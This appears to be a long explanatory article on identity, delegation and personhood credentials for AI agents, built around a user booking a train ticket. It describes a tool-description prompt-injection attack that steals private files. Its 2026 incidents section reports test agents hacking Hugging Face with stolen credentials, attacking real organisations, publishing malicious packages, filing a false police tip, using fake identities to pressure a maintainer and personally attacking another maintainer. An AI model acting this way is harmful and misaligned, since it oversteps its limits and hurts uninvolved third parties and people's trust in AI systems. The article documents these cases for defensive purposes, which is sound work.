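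Inside one company, a single server can identify every agent and issue every token. If the fare finder belongs to another company, the rail company has to decide whether to accept that company's credentials and how to interpret its names. If each provider makes a separate agreement with each shop, 50 providers and 200 shops could need 10,000 agreements. The logs are also divided. The provider has a record of what Ana asked for, the fare finder's company has a record of what its agent searched for, and the rail company has a record of what somebody bought. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also serve several principals in one task. If Ana's agent is also booking for a colleague, it has to use the right person's token at each step or it may charge the wrong one.

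Standards for signing people in to another company's service have existed for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* argues that companies have not adopted an equivalent for agents. Its example is Muse, Meta's shopping agent, which Amazon blocked from making purchases. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to capture customers' credentials. Meta answered that it keeps the credentials in secure storage that the model never reads. Both statements could be true, because secure storage protects the password from the model but does not show Amazon whether Muse or the customer is using the account.

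Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a short text in their requests, but any program could copy that text. A delegation token would be much better evidence, but Amazon would have to trust the token's issuer, and Meta would have to make its agent recognisable to a shop that might block it.

Some of the missing pieces are in development. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a draft standard for passing the details of an authorization along a chain of calls and narrowing that authorization at each step, but it is meant for services within one trusted domain. Another draft, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, lets an employer's login system vouch for a user to an outside application. That suits a company whose suppliers already trust its login system, but Ana and the rail company have no employer in common. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper that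 the OpenID Foundation (2026) cites in its reply to NIST, concludes that today's frameworks handle simple agent scenarios, but that delegated authority for highly autonomous agents remains a long-term problem.

### Signed purchases

Even a well-designed token mainly tells the rail company what it may allow. If Ana later disputes the charge, her bank also needs to know what she agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which the company announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates for this purpose. The original version had three:

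- An intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy while the user is away, with limits such as a price and a deadline.
- A cart mandate lists the exact goods and price. The shop signs it, and the user signs it too if she is present to approve the purchase.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the user was present.

Ana would sign an intent mandate on her phone for one seat to Porto before 18:00, at a maximum of 80 euros. The rail site would sign an offer of a seat at 62 euros. Software could then compare the two and reject the purchase if the price or time fell outside her limits.

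The mandates give a court or a bank more evidence than a log entry in Ana's name. The law is less settled. At a conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Courts and legislators have also developed law on delegation, but with human representatives in mind.

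A signature also doesn't prove that a mandate matches what Ana wanted. She might have wanted a direct train, forgotten to say so and signed a mandate that allows two changes. At the same conference, Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, made the related point that an agent can show that a valid passkey authenticated it even though nobody has verified the user's specific intent. More detailed mandates would help, but reading them would take up some of the time Ana hoped to save by using an agent.

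### When the agent has to trust a tool or another agent

In a chain of delegation, the agent also becomes a relying party. Before it sends Ana's travel plans to another company's fare-finding agent, it has to identify that agent and decide whether to use it.

In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents that Google introduced in 2025, each agent has a card, a file that lists its name, address, skills and accepted authentication methods. The card is normally at a fixed path on the operator's domain, and the operator may sign it. Ana's agent can fetch the card over TLS, verify the signature and check that the signing key belongs to an operator its provider trusts. The signature lets the agent detect changes to the card even if it comes from a directory that someone else maintains. But a dishonest operator can still sign a card that falsely advertises "finds the cheapest fares". Without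 a list of trusted operators, the agent will also accept a well-made card from anyone.

The same difficulty arises with tools. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way to connect models to outside data and programs. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP relies on OAuth and the related standard OpenID Connect for delegation and authentication. These help the server establish who is calling it. The agent, in turn, can use TLS to check a remote server's domain, but a tool that runs on Ana's computer has no domain.

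Authenticating the server does not make its tool descriptions safe. The model has to read a tool's description to use the tool, so the description enters the same stream of text as Ana's request. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack with a tool that appeared to add two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. A fare tool's description could include similar instructions to send Ana's discount card number, and it would still come from the right server with a valid certificate.

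Integrity labels can limit the damage. If only Ana, her provider and the rail company may read the card number, FIDES would block any attempt to send it to the fare tool's operator, regardless of the tool's description. If every description were treated as untrusted, however, the planning model would have read untrusted text before its first step and could lose the right to pay. A provider can instead review a description, approve it and mark it as trusted.

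That approval applies only to the text the reviewer saw, and the server can later send a harmful description under the same name and certificate. The agent's software can store a fingerprint *H(d)* of the approved description *d* and require a new review if the fingerprint changes. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate servers, since their tools improve over time and MCP has a message for announcing changes to a tool list.

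A fingerprint of the description also does not detect changes to the program behind it. The fare tool could keep the same description and begin to hide the cheapest trains. If the provider runs the tool itself, it can keep a reviewed version of the code, but it must then review security fixes before applying them. It cannot do this for a tool on someone else's server. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, uses the term "identity drift" for a similar problem, in which an agent's capabilities change while its level of trust and authorization stays the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

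MCP also has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user during a task. It is useful for finding out whether Ana prefers a window seat, but NIST warns that a request for her password can come through the same feature and lead her back to the shared account. Using elicitation for sensitive information goes against the protocol's guidance, but that guidance doesn't prevent a malicious tool from doing it.

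### NIST's project and its ten tenets

NIST began collecting views on these problems in February 2026. In a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, it proposed to show how existing identity standards could work for agents, and asked what was missing. Its questions included whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to bind a human approval to what the agent then does.

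The project also covers part of the agent's side of the problem. Booth and colleagues propose to track the provenance of users' prompts and of the data an agent takes in, so that access rules can take it into account, much as FIDES does with its labels. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection and limit its effects. But they would use provenance to decide which actions to permit, and they do not propose a way to check whether a fare is correct.

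The first phase focused on agents within organisations, where one party can control both the agents and the systems they use. It left out external agents from untrusted sources, which is what Ana's agent is to a rail company that doesn't know its provider.

Ryan Galluzzo of NIST told the conference covered by Biometric Update that the paper drew around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts such work. More respondents wanted to extend the existing standards than to build something new. SpruceID, which makes digital credentials, asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with capabilities carried in credentials, an approach close to the one Hardy proposed in 1988. The OpenID Foundation said that identity systems cannot yet deliver the detailed control that people and agents expect.

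On 27 October, NIST published ten tenets for such systems in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). They apply to both business and consumer agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* groups their main requirements, which would mean roughly the following for Ana's errand:

| Requirement | What it would mean for Ana's ticket |
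|---|---|
| Each agent has an accountable identity of its own, traceable to whoever launched it | The log shows the travel agent's name as well as Ana's |
| Access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The agent may buy one ticket until 18:00, and Ana can cancel the permission earlier |
| People take part when the stakes rise | The agent asks Ana before it buys an expensive ticket that she cannot return |
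| What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try | The model can request a payment of 180 euros, but other software refuses it |
| A tamper-evident record preserves the agent's actions | The agent cannot delete the purchase from the log |

NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Preventing a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, minimal permissions, rules kept separate from the agent and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. Limiting a token to 80 euros gives little protection if the agent can reach another token with no limit.

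NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its August post had already described consumer agents as a harder case, because a shop has little or no control over how a visitor's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user. There may also be no standard for how often an agent should ask for approval. NIST compares overly frequent requests to an attack in which criminals send login prompts until the user accepts one out of habit.

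NIST plans to test the tenets in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with working examples. In September it outlined a demonstration for agents that help develop and run software, according to FedScoop. Such agents work inside an organisation that can register them and read their logs. NIST has since decided to study consumer uses too, which could include agents like Ana's. A shop would still need a way to deal with a provider it does not know.

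## 2026: incidents in which an agent's identity was missing, late or false

NIST's tenets would make every agent traceable to whoever launched it. In the incidents that became public in 2026, the people affected could seldom trace the agent that way. They had an account name, a few log entries or a form with blank fields, and most learned whose agent it was only when somebody told them.

Many of these agents were being tested, often without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an agent like Ana's would misbehave. They better show how hard it is to trace an agent without an identifier.

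### From the act to the operator

The table shows when each act happened, when the affected party noticed it, and when someone first linked it to an operator. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Act | Affected party noticed | Operator identified | How the operator became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July | 20 July | OpenAI compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face |
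| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government was told | 10 September at the latest | Notice to the government |
| Three organisations reached during Anthropic's tests | April at the earliest | Two had not noticed by 27 July | 24 July | Anthropic searched its own transcripts |
| A fourth organisation reached during Anthropic's tests | January | No date published | August | Anthropic found more transcripts |
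| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October, when Anthropic told them | 28 September | Anthropic found it in its own test |

Of the affected parties in this section, only Hugging Face is known to have noticed on its own, and the date it did so is uncertain. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests the 13th or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, based on a Wall Street Journal report, implies that Hugging Face noticed the attack around the 11th, since the company ended it two days after detecting it.

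The Medicare delay comes to 84 days, which Parnes (2026) also reports in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He puts the delay in a Google case at about four months. Parnes co-founded a security company and the article is an opinion piece, so these figures are weaker evidence than dates from the companies' own incident reports.

A log that identifies an agent can be of no use until somebody has a reason to read it. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its tests but took months to detect incidents in them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began its review on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. Members of Congress complained in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for roughly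 three months. The review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a separate batch. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic found that batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### What connected the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face could tell what kind of attacker it was facing, an autonomous AI agent system, but not whose. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either. By its own account, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the 16th.)

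OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Nobody had designed these traces to identify an agent, and the match depended on the two companies' willingness to share their findings.

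Other names identified the wrong people. The agents used Hugging Face users' credentials, so an access log would have shown the names of account holders who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face also had to correct its public account of the incident on 30 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that an unknown third party had put a program online under the name CyberGym, which is also the name of a public security benchmark. OpenAI's agents used that program during the attack. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, had no part in deploying the program.

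With a Web Bot Auth signature from OpenAI, Hugging Face would have known whom to call on the day it noticed the attack. But these agents probably would not have carried one. They sent requests through other people's services and under other people's credentials, and a provider can sign only traffic that passes through its own software.

Separate credentials for each running agent might have helped more inside OpenAI, where many test runs shared one credential for the internal software store. But they would still have needed a well-protected signing key. On 19 July, agents in another test recovered a copied key and used it to make an administrator token, which the server accepted as genuine.

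### Mistaking a real company for a fictional one

In Anthropic's tests, the agents also failed to establish whose systems they were dealing with. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to find secret information on another machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

In one exercise, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, it found the real one and treated it as the target because the names matched. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

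Claude Mythos 5 took genuine certificates as evidence that the internet was fake, because it did not recognise the certificate authorities that had issued them. It also treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. A browser would have checked the certificates against its built-in list of authorities, but the model relied on what it had learned in training.

The same agent also created an identity for itself. To publish a package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, it needed an email address to open an account. One email provider required a phone number, which the agent failed to obtain, so it found a free provider that didn't require one. Other people's systems ran the malicious package 15 times before PyPI removed it. The registry had only an account name and an email address that led to no person.

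In the third incident, an internal research model broke into a machine before noticing that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise. Here, the evidence of ownership did make the model stop.

An agent identifier would have done little to help the two organisations that had noticed nothing, because they would have had to look for it in their logs. A clear list of the systems that belonged to the exercise would have been more useful. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if its instructions had included one. Such a list would work better if ordinary software enforced it, since Opus 4.7 found a reason to continue even after recognising a real company.

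The fourth incident supports this. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that its target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it always answered, wrongly, that the machine was part of the exercise, saying 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise and otherwise that it was a real machine.

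### A witness who did not exist

Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the page's tip form and did not break into anything. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the agent wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it left the fields for a name and contact details blank.

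An AI agent submitted a false homicide tip, which a spam filter caught before it reached any investigator. According to the police department's dates, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after the agent sent it and took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, create an account or enter personal data. These precautions were sensible, but they ruled out the usual ways a visitor tells a website who they are. A signed web request would have avoided this conflict, because it identifies the provider without an account or personal data.

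A signature would more plausibly have been present in this case than in any of the others, because the agent was browsing the public web in a test that Anthropic ran and wasn't trying to hide. The police site would still have had to check signatures and treat a tip from an AI company's agent differently from a witness's. It could then have refused the form at once, so a signature could have prevented this act as well as revealing who was behind it. But a police force that wants anonymous tips can't require every visitor to identify themselves.

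Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which made the tip public on 9 October, describes other forms that Claude wrongly submitted on real websites. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. The agency would have received what looked like a citizen's application.

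In another case from the same report, Mythos 5 found access tokens in a local government website's settings file and used them to get map data from the server. The tokens were valid but had not been issued to Claude. A token tied to a key pair would have been harder to reuse, unless the private key was in the same file.

### Invented reviewers and unknown owners

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an agent deliberately using false identities. In a cybersecurity test in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the outside world across 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute found no resulting harm, and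 cautions against reading the numbers as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

This was a small Sybil attack on a person. Software projects often rely on several people reviewing a change, and one agent can pose as several people. An ordinary agent identifier would not have helped, since the agent would have had to attach it to personas meant to look independent. The maintainer needed evidence that each account belonged to a different person. Without it, the maintainer could still judge the code, and refusing the change was enough.

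Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that people were supposed only to watch, opened in January 2026 without checking who was behind each account. Researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to its database and found about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. At that average, a thousand agents agreeing with one another could belong to eleven or twelve people, or fewer, because one person could register as several owners.

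People could also post on Moltbook while posing as agents. This is the reverse of the problem CAPTCHAs address, and it is just as hard to solve. Attestation could show that a particular program sent a post, but a person can dictate every word to the program. A verified link from each account to its owner would have been more useful because readers could then have counted owners. Anyone running many accounts to appear popular would have had good reason to avoid such a link.

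In February, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. The agent had a stable account name, so Shambaugh could recognise it if it came back, but he could not find out who ran it. Someone later came forward anonymously as the operator.

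A credential linking the agent to a responsible person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, would have helped him. The agent would probably have carried one only if the code-hosting site required it. Its operator ran it with free software and did not need a provider's permission. The operator also stayed anonymous even after coming forward, and so was unlikely to add one voluntarily.

### Tracing an agent and stopping it

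Identifying an agent's operator after an incident can still help stop further activity sooner. Hugging Face had contained the attack by the time OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, but OpenAI's tests were still running, and on 19 July agents were gaining further access to OpenAI's own systems. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whom to call, OpenAI could have stopped those tests up to a week earlier.

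On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices include channels through which outsiders can report a problem. They also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. Examples include unauthorised messages to outside parties.

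A reporting channel is of little use to a police department that doesn't know which company to contact, so it works best with an identifier that the affected party can read. The definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by prompt injection. If the comment under the fare made Ana's agent reserve hundreds of seats, the event would not count primarily as a control incident, but it would look like one to the rail company, which would need the same contact details.

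Prevention requires a check before the action takes effect. Amazon could refuse an agent it recognised, and a police site could refuse a form from a signed agent. A rule against agents that identify themselves would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it used other people's credentials. Most of the identifiers discussed here would have worked best on agents that were merely careless, such as the one that sent the tip.

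### The incidents that nobody disclosed

Most of the dates in the table come from the companies whose agents were responsible. Anthropic has withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request, which makes its account hard to check independently. The Philadelphia case is better supported because the police published their own dates.

The known cases are also a selected sample. An incident usually became public because an operator kept records, searched them and decided to publish, or because a victim noticed. An AI expert interviewed by Reuters and quoted in Mint suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. Parnes, whose company sells protection against such incidents, counts about 30 disclosed cases but puts his own tally at over 80. Without a published list, nobody can tell how many of his cases would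 meet a stricter definition.

The selection of incidents probably makes agents look easier to trace than they are. Cases never traced to an operator have no date for the table's fourth column, and leaving them out shortens the average delay. Large AI companies also keep transcripts of their tests, while a person running an agent at home may keep none. On the other hand, the disclosed incidents include unusually serious ones, and they come from tests that gave agents more freedom than most customers do. These incidents cannot show what share of agents on the web lack an identifier or misuse one.

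## 2024 to 2026: proving that a person stands behind an agent

Readers of Moltbook, the social network for agents, could not see how few people ran its accounts. A shop that admits unknown agents likewise cannot tell how many people are behind them. Signatures do not solve this, because one person can create any number of keys. The shop could ask for a passport, but it would then learn far more about Ana than it needs to sell her a ticket.

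A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without showing which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for such a system. First, each issuer gives a person at most one credential and takes steps against theft and transfer, such as an early expiry date. Second, the holder appears under a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

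The idea depends on two things that AI systems cannot do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break good cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs some link to the physical world. An issuer has three main ways to check that an applicant is a person it has not enrolled before:

- It can rely on documents such as passports or tax numbers. This is only as good as the documents, and some people have none.
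- It can measure an iris or a fingerprint. Nearly everyone has one, but the issuer then handles very sensitive data and has to trust the scanning device.
- It can ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. Vouching is good evidence that somebody exists, but a person with two separate circles of friends may get two credentials.

Adler and colleagues do not recommend any of the three, and say that they disagree among themselves about the merits.

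### A signature on a hidden message

An issuer that checks Ana's passport learns who she is, so to protect her privacy it must certify her without being able to recognise the certificate later. One tool for this is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s for digital cash.

In the version based on RSA, a common signature method, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number. All calculations are modulo *N*, which means that only the remainder after division by *N* counts. Ana's phone makes up a random serial number and computes its fingerprint *m*. Then:

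1. The phone picks another random number *r* and sends the issuer *b* = *m* · *rᵉ*.
2. The issuer confirms that Ana is entitled to a token and returns *bᵈ*, which equals *mᵈ* · *r*.
3. The phone divides by *r*, which leaves *s* = *mᵈ*, a valid signature on *m*.
4. Later, the phone shows a site the serial number and *s*, and the site checks that *sᵉ* = *m*.

With toy numbers, let *N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The phone sends 5 × 8 = 40, which leaves 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and the phone halves this to get 14. The site computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen 7 and 28, while the site has seen 5 and 14. Another token with a different *r* would also have produced the 7, so the two of them cannot match their records. (A real *N* has hundreds of digits.)

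The site stores the serial number so that nobody can use the token twice. But if Ana returns with a second token, the site cannot tell that she has been there before. Such tokens can replace a CAPTCHA, but they do not let a site limit each person to one account.

### A different pseudonym for each site

A zero-knowledge proof can provide such a limit. It convinces a site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana's phone picks a secret number *x* and computes a public key *y* = *gˣ*, where *g* is a fixed number. The arithmetic is again modular, so nobody can work out *x* from *y*. When Ana enrols, the issuer lets her add this one key to a public list.

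The phone can prove that it knows *x* without revealing it:

1. It picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *gᵏ*.
2. The site replies with a random challenge *c*.
3. The phone answers *z* = *k* + *c* · *x*.
4. The site checks that *gᶻ* = *t* · *yᶜ*.

The phone could not answer an unpredictable challenge without *x*. The answer does not reveal *x*, because the random *k* masks it.

This exchange still reveals *y*, and so Ana's place on the list. To hide that, the phone runs the exchange for every key on the list at once. Anyone who knows a challenge in advance can fake an answer by picking *z* first and then computing the *t* that fits. The site therefore fixes only the sum of all the challenges. The phone chooses every challenge except the one for its own key and fakes those answers. The sum then determines the remaining challenge, and the phone gives a real answer to it. The site learns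 only that at least one answer must be real. Systems with millions of members use shorter proofs of the same statement.

The phone also sends a pseudonym *n* = *hˣ*, where *h* is a number computed from the site's name. A matching check in the same exchange shows that *n* comes from the same secret as a key on the list. Ana's *n* is the same on every visit to the rail site but different on the bus company's site, and the companies cannot link the two values. Adler and colleagues call this value a nullifier and trace the idea to digital cash, where it stops people from spending a coin twice.

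The rail company can now store *n* and count. If it accepts *q* issuers and allows *a* accounts per credential, one person can open at most *a* · *q* accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, the limit is three, so somebody who wants 1,000 accounts needs the credentials of at least 333 other people. The issuers act as the central authority that Douceur found necessary, but they do not need to know what anyone does with the credential.

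A single issuer would limit the number of credentials per person more tightly, but people it refused couldn't get one elsewhere. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers and a small limit on the number of credentials each person can hold.

In principle, Ana's agent could count sources in the same way. Five travel sites could each send a proof based on a shared label, such as the date and the railway line, instead of on their own names. If one man owned all five sites and had only one credential, the agent would receive the same pseudonym five times. But a bus company could get around this by asking five employees to supply the proofs, and separate owners could still copy one another.

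### What a credential cannot show

The proof shows that somebody with access to *x* took part. That may not be the person who enrolled, because people can lend, rent or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" wherever sites don't limit how often a credential can be used. People would verify accounts and pass them to bots, much as low-paid workers already solve CAPTCHAs for them at a fraction of a cent each.

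Limits on each credential make farming more expensive, and short expiry dates make a rented credential less valuable. The risk of suspension also discourages lending, but the scheme's privacy weakens this deterrent. A ban at the rail site applies only to the holder's pseudonym there and doesn't affect their use of other sites. Someone who never takes the train therefore loses almost nothing by renting out that pseudonym.

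Ana can also use her credential to vouch for her own agent, which Adler and colleagues count as a benefit. The rail company would learn that a real person is behind the agent, and could suspend the pseudonym if that person ignored complaints. An auction site could tell that six agents making suspiciously low offers for the same item belong to one buyer. However, a company with a large claim for damages cannot sue a pseudonym. The credential also does not show that Ana approved this purchase or that her agent understood her.

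If she copied *x* to her agent, a stranger who hijacked the agent could use *x* to open accounts on any site that accepts the credential. Keeping *x* on her phone and approving each proof there is much safer, although it means interrupting her.

### Four schemes from 2026

Companies and one government took up the idea in 2026, in rather different forms:

| Scheme | What the site learns | Who issues | Latest status |
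|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | An issuer has vouched for a person or an authorised bot, but not which one | Websites that know their users well; none named so far | Proposed |
| Trusted Agent Delegation | From nothing about the user to an identifier that stays the same everywhere | The agent's operator or a third party | Proposed, with one related control in early access |
| x401 | Whatever the site requests and the holder agrees to show | Any issuer the site accepts | Launched, with a public specification |
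| Estonia's AI ID codes | For whom an agent acts, and within what limits | The state | Planned |

Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) on 22 June with the shopping platform Shopify and the makers of the Firefox, Chrome and Edge browsers. A site that already has good reason to think Ana is a person would give her browser anonymous tokens, which the browser could present to other sites. The rail company could accept these tokens instead of a CAPTCHA. According to Search Engine Journal, nobody can link two uses of the tokens, so the tokens alone would not let the company recognise someone it had banned.

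PACT has impressive backers, but they have released nothing that a site could use, and Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* reports that they have announced no timetable. It is also unclear how well PACT suits agents, and Search Engine Journal argues that it leaves out those that act on their own. Ana's agent acts only partly on its own, since she set the task but may be in a meeting when it pays. A token could show that a person was there at the start, but not what she allowed the agent to do.

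x401, which the identity company Proof launched in June, deals more directly with permission. It uses the web's existing status code 401, with which a server refuses a request that lacks valid credentials. Proof's *Introducing x401* and Proof's product page describe an exchange that would work as follows for Ana's ticket:

1. The agent asks the rail site to make a purchase.
2. The site answers with a 401 response, whose header lists the proof it requires and includes a nonce against replay.
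3. The agent forwards the request to the wallet app on Ana's phone, which holds her credentials.
4. She approves, and the wallet returns a signed proof tied to the nonce, with the limits she has set.
5. The agent passes the proof on, and the site checks the issuer, the claim and the permitted action before it sells the ticket.

The site has to link Ana's proof to the agent making the request to stop a different agent from presenting it. Proof's *x401* specification lets each site decide which kinds of agent identifier it accepts, so an agent that works with one shop may not work with another.

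The site can ask for anything from proof that Ana is human to her verified legal identity. Her wallet can reveal one fact, such as that she is over 18, without the rest of her record, but this protects her only if shops ask for little. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* reports Proof's claim that the protocol is the missing link for agents. The article names only one user, the payments company Circle, which also endorsed the launch. x401 is therefore in use, but there is little evidence yet that shops want it. Proof plans to submit the protocol to the FIDO Alliance.

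Trusted Agent Delegation is a framework for deciding how much a site should ask. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare set it out on 5 November in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes its four levels of identification:

- At the "nothing" level, the site knows only the agent.
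- At the "session" level, it can tell which requests come from one running instance.
- At the "account" level, a stable identifier connects a user's requests across sessions.
- At the "unique" level, meant for high-risk actions, a third party supplies an identifier that persists everywhere.

A site could let anyone look at fares, ask for an account identifier when someone reserves a seat, and require the highest level only for an unusually large order. The agent's operator would have to act on complaints about individual users, as email providers do with reports of spam.

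Both sponsors stand to gain from the framework. Cloudflare sells tools for managing agents. Tools for Humanity helps to run World ID, an iris-based credential that would qualify for the highest level. By the company's count, World ID has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. These interests don't make the framework wrong, but sites should want to hear from people who sell neither product. The coalition behind the framework had not named its members three days later, when Rijo (2026) reported on it in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, and Biometric Update found no dates for the next steps.

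Estonia already issues digital identities to people and plans to create them for AI agents too. According to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the prime minister and his advisory board agreed in June to develop codes for agents that act for people, companies or organisations. A code might, for example, allow an agent to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit, according to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*. Desmarais (2026), in *Estonia creates AI ‘ID Codes’ to govern autonomous agents*, reports that the government hopes the codes will let people automate work without giving an agent access to all their data.

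That would suit Ana's limit of 80 euros very well, but it would probably not make her anonymous. Adler and colleagues point out that Estonia's identity card does not hide which citizen is using it, because it is meant for signing contracts and dealing with officials under one's own name.

### One bad client out of four

In Cloudflare's post, a personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. One of them uses her to guess passwords at a bank, and the bank can stop him or her only by banning Ezra, which locks out the other three.

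Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara and Dev all use agents from one provider, and Dev's agent keeps reserving seats on the rail site and abandoning them. What the rail company can do depends on what it receives:

| The site receives | It can block | Effect on the other three | How Dev can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's signature | The whole provider | They are locked out | Through another provider |
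| A hashed user ID | Dev's account | None | With a new account |
| A pseudonym from a personhood credential | Dev on this site | They need credentials too | With another issuer's credential or a borrowed one |
| A named identity | Dev under any account or provider | The site knows their names as well | With a stolen or borrowed identity |

If the company has only the provider's signature, as in Web Bot Auth, it could try limiting the provider to 40 reservations a day, but Dev's agent might use all 40 early in the morning. The company could also complain to the provider, as Trusted Agent Delegation envisages, but that works only if the provider acts.

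The hashed user ID is the furthest along. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare offers it in early access, as part of a product that also flags logins and sign-ups made by personal agents. A site can block one account by its hash and keep serving everyone else who uses the same agent. This would solve the rail company's immediate problem if Dev has logged in.

It would be less useful against password guessing. If the hash stands for the account named in the login, blocking that account would lock out the victim instead of the attacker. A hash also gives limited privacy, because anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match unless the software mixes in a secret.

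A named identity gives the company the most power, because it can refuse Dev whichever agent he uses and can take him to court. But Ana, Ben and Clara must also give their names before anyone has done anything wrong. An account is probably enough to deal with abandoned seats, but the company has a much better reason to ask for a name when the risk is a fraudulent order worth thousands of euros.

### Laws that require disclosure

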